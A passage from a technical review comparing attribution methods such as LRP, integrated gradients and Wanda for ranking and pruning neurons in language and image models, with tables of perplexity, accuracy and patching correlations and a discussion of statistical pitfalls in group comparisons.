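| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Average activation | 93,828 | 89,751 | 139,874 | 65,913 | 188 million |
| Weight size | 364,252 | 48,289 | 1.05 million | 7.38 million | 316,743 |
| Wanda, by row | 359,248 | 347,227 | 360,083 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
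| Random | 548,318 | 101,662 | 762,286 | 7.19 million | 3.16 billion |

A perplexity of 66 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 66 tokens. LLaMA-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would score about 128,000. Removal guided by the activation, weight-size and Wanda rankings raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity above that, which means the model put high probability on wrong tokens. The three attribution rankings did far better on every model. LRP did better than integrated gradients on the two smallest models and worse on the other three.

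Even so, none of these pruned models is usable. The best result for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 66, is more than six times the intact model's perplexity. Accuracy on eight sets of questions makes the damage clearer, and it is much less kind to LRP:

| Ranking, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Accuracy, 10% of rows removed | Accuracy, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Combined | 58.0% | 39.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 58.4% | 38.3% |
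| LRP | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| Random | 31.3% | 31.6% |

By this measure, LRP was hardly better than random order at 10% and slightly worse at 30%, although its perplexity was about 900 times lower. The model's output was closer to ordinary text under LRP, but it could no longer answer questions. LRP did better on two other models. With 10% of rows removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 55.3% under LRP and to 31.6% under random order. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.5% under LRP and to 37.5% under random order.

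Gemma is also an exception to the general failure of activation-based rankings. Removing the lowest 10% of its rows by average activation or by Wanda did no measurable harm, while removing the lowest 10% by LRP nearly doubled perplexity, to 36. At 20%, both activation-based rankings had destroyed the model. Gemma-3-12B also accepts images, which may explain the result at 10%. Eswar and colleagues count exactly seven prunable layers per block in the other four models but 499 layers for Gemma's 38 blocks, so the list may include image-processing rows that text never activates. Activation-based rankings would put such rows at the bottom, and removing them could not affect a test on text.

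The damage doesn't always grow with the number of rows removed. Under the combined ranking, the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B was 323 with 15% of rows removed and 75 with 25% removed. Removing more rows evidently undid some of the harm from the earlier removals, as happened in two of Yeom and colleagues' VGG-16 runs.

### The right layers or the right rows?

The layer-matched controls qualify the result for LRP further. These are perplexities after the removal of 30% of rows:

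| Rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's lowest | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as LRP removed | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients' lowest | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as integrated gradients removed | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Combined ranking's lowest | 66 | 187 |
| Lowest after averaging LRP's ranks with shuffled ranks | 119 | 276 |

Removing random rows did less damage than removing the rows LRP chose when both took the same number from each layer (459 against 830, and 649 against 724). Eswar and colleagues give no spread for these random controls, so the differences may be due to chance. But there is no sign that LRP picked better rows within a layer than random selection would have. Nearly all of its large advantage over ordinary random removal came from how many rows it took from each layer.

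Integrated gradients did identify rows. Removing the rows it chose produced about a thirteenth of the perplexity that removing its matched control did on LLaMA, and about a fourteenth on Qwen. The researchers compare both controls with the combined ranking and conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain that ranking's success. This is correct for the combined ranking, but their figures don't support the same conclusion for LRP alone.

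To check whether averaging two lists helps by itself, the researchers shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging them with LRP's. The result, in the last row of the table, is even odder. Perplexity was 119, down from 830 with LRP alone. Perhaps LRP alone removes almost all the neurons in a few layers and the shuffled ranks spread the removals more evenly across layers, though the experiment doesn't test this.

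Removing only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30% left LLaMA's perplexity at 10.7, almost the same as before. Agreement between the methods may be a useful safety check, but some of the improvement may come from removing fewer rows. Two different sets of 30% must share less than 30%, and the paper doesn't state that this set was as large as the others.

### Why LRP has the largest gap

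Eswar and colleagues summarise the paired test in one number, the validity gap, which is the perplexity after most-relevant-first removal minus the perplexity after least-relevant-first removal. The table shows this gap for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%, with the ratio of the two perplexities added.

| Ranking | Lowest rows removed | Highest rows removed | Validity gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 10,000 |
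| Combined | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 23,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 14,000 |
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 6.7 |
| Wanda, by row | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 2.7 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | 0.8 |

LRP has by far the largest gap, although removing its lowest-ranked rows did more than eight times as much damage as removing those of integrated gradients. The gap comes almost entirely from the most-relevant-first figure, since subtracting 830 from 8.32 million barely changes it, and subtracting 66 instead would make little difference.

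That figure is also the less informative of the two. Perplexities of 1.4 million and 8.3 million both describe a ruined model, and the difference between them depends on how little probability it gives the correct tokens. The figure is erratic as well. With 35% of rows removed instead of 30%, LRP's most-relevant-first perplexity fell from 8.32 million to 1.40 million, and integrated gradients had the larger gap. On Gemma, the random ranking had a gap of −3 billion, more than a thousand times as large in size as LRP's gap on the same model (2.4 million). A random order has no real top or bottom, so that gap is noise.

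The ratio weights both figures equally, and by that measure the combined ranking comes first and LRP third. The least-relevant-first figure is more useful than either summary to an engineer who wants to prune.

### Rankings that repeat and are still wrong

Checking whether a ranking repeats takes much less work than removing anything, but Eswar and colleagues found that repeatability is a poor guide to what removal does. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, as the first section described, the ranking by average activation changed less than LRP's between 8 and 128 passages (a correlation of 0.994 against 0.913) but failed the removal test. About 97% of the rows that average activation ranked in the lowest 30% with 8 passages were still there with 128, compared with 78% for LRP.

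Wanda's ranking was the most repeatable, with a correlation of 0.9998, but more data made it worse. Its perplexity under least-relevant-first removal rose from 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128, while LRP's fell from 1,092 to 830. Wanda's ranking is repeatable, whether or not it is right, because its score for a row depends partly on the weights, which are the same for every passage, and partly on the typical size of the inputs, which varies little between passages. On this model, the ranking correlated negatively with the attribution rankings, at −0.43 with LRP and −0.58 with integrated gradients.

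Integrated gradients gave more repeatable rankings than LRP (0.965) and also chose rows that were safer to remove, so instability is not itself an advantage. Repeatability can show that a researcher has used enough samples, but removal is needed to test whether the scores measure the right thing.

### Why Wanda wins one comparison and loses the other

Wanda's failure here seems to contradict the earlier pruning experiments of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, in which it slightly beat LRP. However, they removed single weights and took the same share from every row, whereas Eswar and colleagues removed whole rows and ranked the rows from all layers together in one list.

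Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed Wanda for the first procedure. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, they explain that the score estimates how much removing a weight would change the output of its row, so they compare each weight only with others in the same row. On language models, this worked consistently better than comparing weights across a layer, even when they ranked by weight size alone, so the benefit came from comparing within rows and not just from Wanda's formula. They did not see the same pattern in image classifiers.

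To score a whole row, Eswar and colleagues add up the scores of its weights:

score of row i = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| × (typical size of input j)

The sum roughly measures how large the row's output could be, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it. Suppose an early layer has 100 rows with scores between 1 and 2, and a late layer has 100 rows with scores between 10 and 20 because its inputs are larger. Removing the lowest 30% from a single ranking of all 200 rows would remove 60 of the early layer's 100 outputs and none of the late layer's. Removing 30% of the weights within each row would affect both layers equally and leave every output partly intact. In the real models, Wanda's scores also rose towards the last layers, while LRP and integrated gradients assigned more importance to early and middle layers.

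The rescaling from earlier makes a ReLU neuron's incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, without changing the network's function. It doesn't affect the rankings in the original Wanda procedure, which compares weights within a row. The incoming weights' scores all grow tenfold, so their order within the row stays the same. The outgoing weights' scores don't change, because their input is ten times larger. But the summed score of the neuron's row also grows tenfold, which moves the row up a list that spans the network. Rescaling doesn't change relevance under the basic rule, so relevance is better suited to such a list.

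The two results are therefore compatible. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues' search for circuits supports this, since LRP did best when it ranked weights across layers and Wanda did best when every row had to lose the same share of its weights. Wanda is suitable for thinning out all rows evenly and needs less compute. The attribution rankings are clearly better for removing whole neurons from a single list, but it isn't known how Wanda would compare if each layer had to lose the same share of rows. That comparison would be worth running, given how well random rows did with LRP's layer allocation.

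### Different rows, same behaviour

Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful prompts, ranking rows by a contrast between those prompts and matched harmless ones. In the chat version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the chosen rows raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 82% with LRP and 84% with integrated gradients, although only 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. Removing random rows matched to LRP's layers lowered refusals to 27%, so the increase with LRP here depended on the particular rows removed, not just their layers.

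Two sets of units can both work even if they have almost nothing in common. Suppose a model has 1,000 units and complies with a request whenever their contributions add up to at least 1. Units 1 to 5 contribute 0.3 each, for a total of 1.5, and the rest contribute nothing. Removing any two of the five lowers the total to 0.9, and the model refuses. If one method chose units 1 and 2 and another chose units 3 and 4, both would succeed. A random pair would succeed about once in 50,000 tries.

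Removing either pair of units is sufficient to produce refusals, so neither pair is the only place that controls whether the model complies. A claim that one pair is the only such place would need evidence that removing other units doesn't have the same effect. Eswar and colleagues claim only sufficiency. That is enough for an engineer who wants to change the behaviour, but finding where the behaviour comes from requires more evidence.

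### Agreement with activation patching

Setting a unit to zero is a crude intervention because the unit may never be zero in normal use. Activation patching instead replaces the unit's value with one from another input. A researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people gives the other a drink. They run the model on the first, overwrite one component's activation with its value from the second, and record how the output changes. The new value is one that the component produces in normal use, although its combination with the rest of the network is still artificial.

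This takes a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effect with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. If a unit has activation a and relevance R, the coefficient ρ is the number for which R = aρ, and the estimate is

estimated effect = (a in the second prompt − a in the first prompt) × ρ

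In a ReLU network under the basic rule, ρ is the gradient and the two methods agree. They differ in language models because of LRP's rules for normalisation layers and smooth activation functions. For a SiLU with an input of 1, for example, LRP uses the ratio of output to input (0.73) instead of the slope (0.93). The table compares the estimates when the input changes to another value:

| New input | True change in output | Estimate from the slope | Estimate from the ratio |
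|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.93 | −0.73 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.86 | −1.46 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The ratio is exact for a change to zero and better than the slope for a change to −1, but worse for a change to 2. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which estimate is better in a real model.

Jafari and colleagues correlated each estimate with the results of activation patching in eight models. They used 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task ("Mary and John went to the shop"). The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention and feed-forward block adds its output.

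| Model | Residual stream: gradients | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: gradients | Attention outputs: RelP | Feed-forward outputs: gradients | Feed-forward outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
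| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP agreed better with patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the exception, attention in GPT-2 small, was close. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs and mostly small for attention outputs, perhaps because the researchers used no special rule for attention.

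This is the best evidence that LRP's backward pass can predict the effect of an intervention, but agreement was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The prompts came from only three sentence templates. Each score was a sum over all the values in a component's output, so the correlations don't concern single neurons. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all twice the true effect could still give a correlation of 1.

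RelP's score is closer to the relevance contrast between two groups than to ordinary relevance. A neuron with the same large activation in both prompts can have high relevance, but its RelP score is zero, and patching it has no effect. For neurons that feed a linear output directly, RelP and the contrast are the same calculation, except that RelP compares two inputs instead of two group averages.

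In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues scored individual neurons. They looked for the neurons in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject, kept only the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the original performance remained on new sentences. Neurons chosen with RelP preserved more of it than neurons chosen with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps where RelP needed one. But it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half the performance.

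Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report that gradient estimates go wrong mainly because the layers after the patched component respond nonlinearly to the change, while the gradient assumes a linear response. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate for the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

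Their remedy adds the next term of the Taylor series. If δ is the change in activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the corrected estimate is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

When the second term is almost as large as the first, the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can therefore score every component with little computation and correct only the doubtful scores. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The single-step correction does nothing for a pure ReLU network, where the second derivatives are zero except at the points where a neuron switches on or off. It also leaves out the terms that describe how two changes interact, so it can't predict the effect of removing thousands of rows together.

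Different methods still pick different units even when they estimate single effects better. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used RelP and a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients to find circuits for six tasks in five language models. Of all the parts in either method's circuit for the same task, 23% were in both circuits when the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 16% when they were neurons. The integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56% for heads and blocks.

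Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits mattered by removing them and measuring how much accuracy fell on new examples. For comparison, they removed random parts of the same number and type from outside the circuit. For most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more. On true-or-false logic problems, removing it made little difference, even though mostly the same heads and blocks had ranked highly from one problem to the next.

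## How the samples, the scored output and the size of unit alter a ranking

Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, but researchers who use only LRP can also get different rankings depending on which samples they average over, which output they explain, and whether they score single neurons or larger units.

### Chance differences in a small group

Suppose an engineer has 50 patients in one group and 5,000 in another, and a neuron's relevance varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the relevance contrast, which is the typical gap between the measured contrast and the true one, is

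√(1/50 + 1/5,000) ≈ 0.14

Nearly all of this error comes from the small group, so doubling the large group barely changes it. Halving the error would require about 200 patients in the small group.

For one neuron chosen in advance, a contrast of three standard errors (0.43) would be good evidence of a difference, because chance produces one that large only 0.27% of the time. But among 10,000 neurons with no true difference, chance produces about 27 such contrasts. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) point out in *Measurement Under Selection* that using the same data to choose a pattern and to measure its strength can make the pattern look stronger than it is. Here, the 27 or so neurons all appear to have contrasts of at least 0.43, although their true contrasts are zero.

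The problem is worse for neurons with very uneven relevance. The neuron from the first section has a relevance of 100 for one patient in a hundred and zero for the rest. A group of 50 has a 60% chance of including none of the patients with nonzero relevance. The neuron's average in that group is then 0, with no spread, while its average in the large group is about 1. The contrast looks seven standard errors from zero even though the groups don't differ.

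Groups this small are common in skin-tone research. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) uses the part of Fitzpatrick17k that dermatologists described in detail, which has 1,524 photographs of light skin and 424 of dark skin. Removing near-duplicates leaves 1,176 of light skin and 242 of dark skin. A near-duplicate adds almost no information, so a standard error based on all 424 would be too small. By the count in *LesionTABE* (2026), Fitzpatrick17k has only 24 photographs of psoriasis on the darkest skin type.

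### Separating real differences from chance

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *False discovery rate regression* (2013) describes two versions. The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false finding. With 10,000 neurons and a limit of 5%, each neuron needs a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a contrast at least as large) below 0.05/10,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

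p-value number k ≤ (k / number of tests) × permitted share

and accepts the first k neurons.

A correction for multiple tests has to count every comparison the engineer made. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to particular concepts, corrects for every pair of neuron and concept. Comparing six skin types in pairs would take 15 tests per neuron, or 150,000 tests for 10,000 neurons.

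Another remedy is to select neurons on half the patients and check them on the other half. To compare these methods, suppose that 20 of the 10,000 neurons have a true contrast of 0.5 and the others have none. On average, an engineer with 50 and 5,000 patients would get roughly these results:

| Rule | Contrast required | False findings | Real neurons found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors | 0.43 | 27 | 14 |
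| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 0.56 | fewer than 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Three standard errors in one half, two in the other | 0.60, then 0.40 | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.65 | 0.05 | 3 |

All three remedies remove nearly all the false findings, but they also miss most of the real neurons. With 200 patients in the small group, the Bonferroni correction would find nearly all 20 of them. Adding patients to the small group therefore helps more than refining the correction. The held-out half also gives an estimate of each contrast without the inflation that selection causes.

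Shuffling the group labels avoids the assumption that averages follow a bell curve. The engineer assigns the labels to patients at random, keeping the group sizes at 50 and 5,000, and recalculates all 10,000 contrasts, each divided by its standard error. The engineer then records the largest, which is due to chance. After 1,000 shuffles, the engineer accepts only neurons whose real contrasts, also divided by their standard errors, exceed the largest chance contrast in at least 95% of the shuffles. Shuffling preserves the uneven distributions and the correlations between neurons, and it needs no new backward passes because each patient's relevances stay the same.

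Repantis and colleagues tested such safeguards while looking for kinds of question that a language model gets wrong, which raises the same statistical problem. In one data set, they shuffled the errors so that none of 41 candidate patterns was real. Their own procedure, which sets its threshold using a limited number of shuffled patterns, still selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of trials, or 8.5% after a check on held-out questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did so in 4.6% of trials before the check and 1.4% after it. However, with only 115 to 160 questions per data set, their own procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. An engineer who finds no group-specific neurons with 50 patients therefore can't conclude that the network treats the groups alike.

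Researchers can also run the whole analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because the statistics were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reproduces the error using 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialised language model, in which some internal components appeared to track whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these findings, but not a contrast between photographs of dark and light skin in a random network, because the pixels differ. That contrast would show how much of the result comes from the photographs rather than from what the network learned.

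Repeating the selection on resampled data also helps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew new data sets from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and selected the important connections in three language models each time. The average overlap was 0.561, measured as the number of connections two selections share divided by the number in either. Two selections of 100 connections each with this overlap would share about 72. On one task, combining scores by their median instead of their sum cut the overlap with a reference selection from 0.571 to 0.086.

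They used gradient-based estimates and name RelP, the LRP-based method of Jafari and colleagues, among the methods whose stability still needs testing. Eswar and colleagues measured the correlation between LRP's rankings on 8 and 128 passages across the whole list, so their result doesn't show how many of the top neurons would stay the same.

### Groups that differ in more than one way

More patients and stricter thresholds don't help with confounding by composition, which occurs when groups differ in their mix of diagnoses, as in the first section's example of eczema and dark skin.

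The counts in *LesionTABE* show a modest imbalance of this kind. Among the Fitzpatrick17k photographs labelled as malignant, eczema or psoriasis, 62% of those showing the second-lightest skin type are malignant, compared with 54% of those showing the darkest. *CIRCLe* (2022) notes that the photographs also vary in lighting, field of view and background, and some have watermarks. If one hospital supplied most of the photographs of dark skin, a neuron that responds to that hospital's lighting could have a large contrast.

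The remedy for a difference in diagnoses is to compare patients who have the same one. This table gives invented average relevances for two neurons, P and Q:

| Diagnosis | Share of light-skin group | Share of dark-skin group | P, light | P, dark | Q, light | Q, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Eczema | 20% | 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

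Neuron P has an overall contrast (relevance for dark skin minus relevance for light skin) of −0.8, but only because fewer of the dark-skin patients have melanoma. Its contrast is zero within each diagnosis. Neuron Q has an overall contrast of zero, although its relevance is 0.8 higher for dark skin in both diagnoses. An engineer who ranked neurons by overall contrast would wrongly choose P over Q.

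The engineer can combine the two diagnoses by averaging their contrasts, giving each diagnosis the same weight in both groups. With 20 melanoma and 30 eczema patients in the small group, a within-diagnosis spread of 1 and equal weights, the standard error is still about 0.14. The answer is much less certain with a single diagnosis such as psoriasis in Fitzpatrick17k, where comparing the 24 photographs of the darkest skin type with the 250 of the second-lightest gives a standard error of 0.21. Many of the data set's 114 conditions will have even fewer photographs, and a condition that appears in only one group can't be compared.

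Whether to adjust for diagnosis depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to shrink a network without harming a clinic's dark-skin patients should average over the diagnoses those patients actually have, because the network can't serve them well without its eczema neurons. Comparing patients within each diagnosis helps find neurons whose effect differs between groups with the same disease, but it doesn't adjust for lighting, severity or anything else the data set doesn't record.

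Mistakes in the labels instead make true contrasts look smaller. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* mentions an audit that found inconsistent skin-type labels in Fitzpatrick17k. If 10% of the patients in each group really belonged to the other, a true contrast of 0.5 would appear as 0.4.

Groups of texts can differ in form as well as content. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts written to different templates tend to activate different circuits, even when the task is the same. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compared prompts that led to toxic replies with passages of ordinary web text, so some of the neurons they selected may respond to the form of the prompts. Eswar and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on refusals, comparing harmful prompts with matched harmless ones.

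### Which output the scores explain

A neuron's rank also depends on the output that LRP starts from. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proposed contrastive LRP to cancel the relevance that classes share. This method divides the target class's score equally among the other classes, propagates it back from them, and subtracts the result from the ordinary explanation.

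*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) points out that dividing the negative relevance equally among the alternatives can hide an important neuron. Suppose a network's logits are 4 for melanoma, 3 for a harmless mole and 0.5 for eczema. One neuron supplies 2 of the melanoma logit, none of the mole logit and all of the eczema logit. Contrastive LRP starts with 4 at melanoma and −2 at each alternative. The neuron receives half of the 4 and all of eczema's −2, so it scores zero. But removing it lowers the melanoma logit to 2, which changes the diagnosis to a harmless mole. The neuron scores 2 if LRP instead explains the difference between the melanoma logit and its closest competitor, the mole logit.

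Language models produce many tokens, so a researcher also has to choose which ones to explain. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra tested the effect of this choice on four small models that write out their reasoning before answering school maths problems. The study measures importance by ablation rather than LRP. It replaces an attention head's output with its average and records how much the model's loss rises on the tokens of either the final answer or the reasoning.

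The final answer was a poor output to score because the reasoning usually states it already, so the model only has to copy it. The loss on the answer tokens was just 0.00009 to 0.0036. In two of the models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the measured importance, which left almost nothing to rank the other heads by.

Mishra then pruned the same number of heads under each ranking, 40 or 44 of 336 in the two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Ranking by the final answer left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower than ranking by the reasoning in one of these models, and 32.2 points lower in the other. These are averages over five runs, each with newly drawn scoring examples, and the loss appeared in every run. Two larger models had only three runs each and gave gaps of 20.5 and −1.1 points, both too uncertain to interpret.

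But copying can't be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer after removing the reasoning from the text, which made the answer once again hard to predict. Pruning by the resulting ranking was just as harmful, with gaps of 27.6 and 35.9 points. A ranking based on the answer alone evidently misses heads that the model needs while it reasons.

LRP might avoid the first problem, because it starts from a logit, which can stay large when the loss is close to zero. The second problem is likely to remain, because each token the model writes becomes a new input, and relevance can't pass back through the choice that produced it. Relevance from the final answer can reach neurons at earlier positions through attention, but it doesn't measure those neurons' part in choosing the reasoning tokens. To score those choices, a researcher would have to explain the reasoning tokens themselves. None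 of the LRP experiments above compares the two options.

Mishra also tried to isolate importance specific to reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on other text. The new ranking differed from the original about as much as new rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other, so the subtraction had no measurable effect. A contrast in relevance between groups has the same weakness. If a neuron's average relevance is 5.0 in one group and 4.8 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.14, both averages are precise to about 3%, but their difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2.

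Removing the 1% of neurons ranked highest by the subtracted score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the 1% with the highest original scores raised it by 0.70. Mishra concludes that protecting "reasoning-specific" neurons is worse than protecting generally important ones. But the original ranking selects neurons for their effect on reasoning, so removing its top 1% should raise that loss more. Whether the neurons with the highest subtracted scores are specific to reasoning depends on how much removing them raises the loss on other text.

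### Single neurons and groups of a hundred

The third choice is the size of the unit. Mishra measured the effect of feed-forward neurons on two separate halves of the data, for single neurons and for groups, in a model with 250,880 such neurons. The rank correlation between the two halves was:

| Neurons per group | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

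The median effect of one neuron on the loss was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings of single neurons therefore didn't repeat, while rankings of groups of 100 mostly did. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in image networks, where removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise.

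The effects of removing single neurons also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the 100 individual effects on the loss was negative in all 50.

Suppose, for example, that two neurons each contribute 3 to an output that should be 4, and the loss is the distance from 4. The output is 6, so the loss is 2. Removing either neuron lowers the output to 3 and the loss to 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 4. Each removal alone changes the loss by −1, but removing both changes it by +2. In Mishra's terms, the individual effects cancel instead of combining into the group's effect.

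Measurement error could also explain some of this result. The individual effects were smaller than the rounding error, so a slight bias in each measurement would build up when 100 were added. Random errors alone would make some of the 50 sums positive, but all were negative, which suggests a systematic cause in either the model or the measurement. Mishra also relied partly on gradient estimates for neurons, which had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with actual ablation. The neuron results come from one model family and one kind of task.

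These findings make it hard to defend a claim that one particular neuron in a large model is responsible for a behaviour, unless its effect is clearly larger than the error and appears again in new data. Even a real effect doesn't make a neuron irreplaceable. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined neurons that were supposed to predict a model's false answers. Switching off nine of them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, more than switching off random neurons in the same layers did. But selections from resampled data had average overlaps of only 0.45 to 0.69, and 19 of 22 selected neurons had a close substitute among those not selected. (The selection method, a classifier that keeps as few neurons as possible, tends to choose arbitrarily between substitutes. LRP scores them all, but a cut-off can still separate two neurons whose scores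 differ only by chance.)

Claims about sets of neurons are easier to test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 others. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the rest with their averages preserved nearly all the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing the 200 eliminated nearly all of it. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two. The result supports the set as a whole but doesn't show that its neurons are ranked correctly.

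To find out what each member does, a researcher would have to remove it in combination with the others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for small groups by testing every possible subset, which is feasible for ten neurons (1,024 subsets) but not for 100. The study also found that setting neurons to zero and substituting their values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

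Larger units have a different drawback, in that they are less specific to a task. Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of units by RelP for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then picked out the units that appeared in at least half the lists. These recurring units made up 78.4% of a typical list when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 4.5% when they were neurons. However, removing a task's own recurring neurons lowered its accuracy by 26.8 points more than removing another task's did, compared with 5.4 points for heads and blocks. An engineer who scores whole blocks would get a more repeatable ranking, but the highest-ranked blocks would probably matter to every group.

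It isn't known whether using groups of 100 neurons would also make LRP's rankings more repeatable. Removing 100 neurons together is one measurement with one rounding error, so the effect can grow while the error stays the same. If the neurons' effects were independent, this alone would raise an agreement of 0.059 to about 0.86. A group's LRP score, however, is the sum of 100 relevance scores and includes the sampling error of each. Agreement would then improve only if the grouped neurons had something in common, such as responding to the same feature.

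The sign test needs a different design for LRP as well. Because of conservation, a group's relevance is always the sum of its members' scores, whether or not their real effects add up. In the two-neuron example, each neuron has a relevance of 3, and the sum correctly predicts that removing both lowers the output by 6, but it doesn't show that removing one neuron reduces the loss while removing both increases it. A researcher would have to remove groups of 1, 10 and 100 neurons, compare the change in the output with the summed relevance, and measure the change in the loss separately. None of these studies has run this test for LRP.

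## Do relevance scores show which parameters a change would affect?

Fine-tuning or editing a network changes its parameters instead of removing units. The network with three hidden neurons shows how well relevance predicts the effect of such changes. It computes f = 2h1 + h2 − h3, where h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and outputs 4 for group A and 5 for group B. The relevance of h3 is −1 for A and 0 for B.

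If the engineer doubles h3's outgoing weight from −1 to −2, A's output falls from 4 to 3 and B's stays at 5, which matches the relevance scores. If the engineer instead raises h3's bias from 0 to 3, A's output falls from 4 to 1 and B's falls from 5 to 4, although h3 had zero relevance for B. The sum for h3 in group B was 1 − 3 = −2, so its ReLU output was 0. The new bias raises the sum to 1, which makes h3 active. Relevance scores describe only the present computation, and a parameter change can activate an inactive neuron, as with neuron C in the first section.

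### Relevance, gradients and second derivatives

Derivatives with respect to the parameters are the standard tools for predicting the effect of a parameter change. In a ReLU network under the basic rule, the relevance of a weight is closely related to its gradient:

relevance of w = w × ∂f/∂w

In the earlier proof, the message along a weight was aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Since aᵢgⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to wᵢⱼ, this message equals the weight times its gradient. As with activations, relevance therefore predicts the effect of a small proportional change to the weight, while the gradient predicts the effect of adding a small fixed amount.

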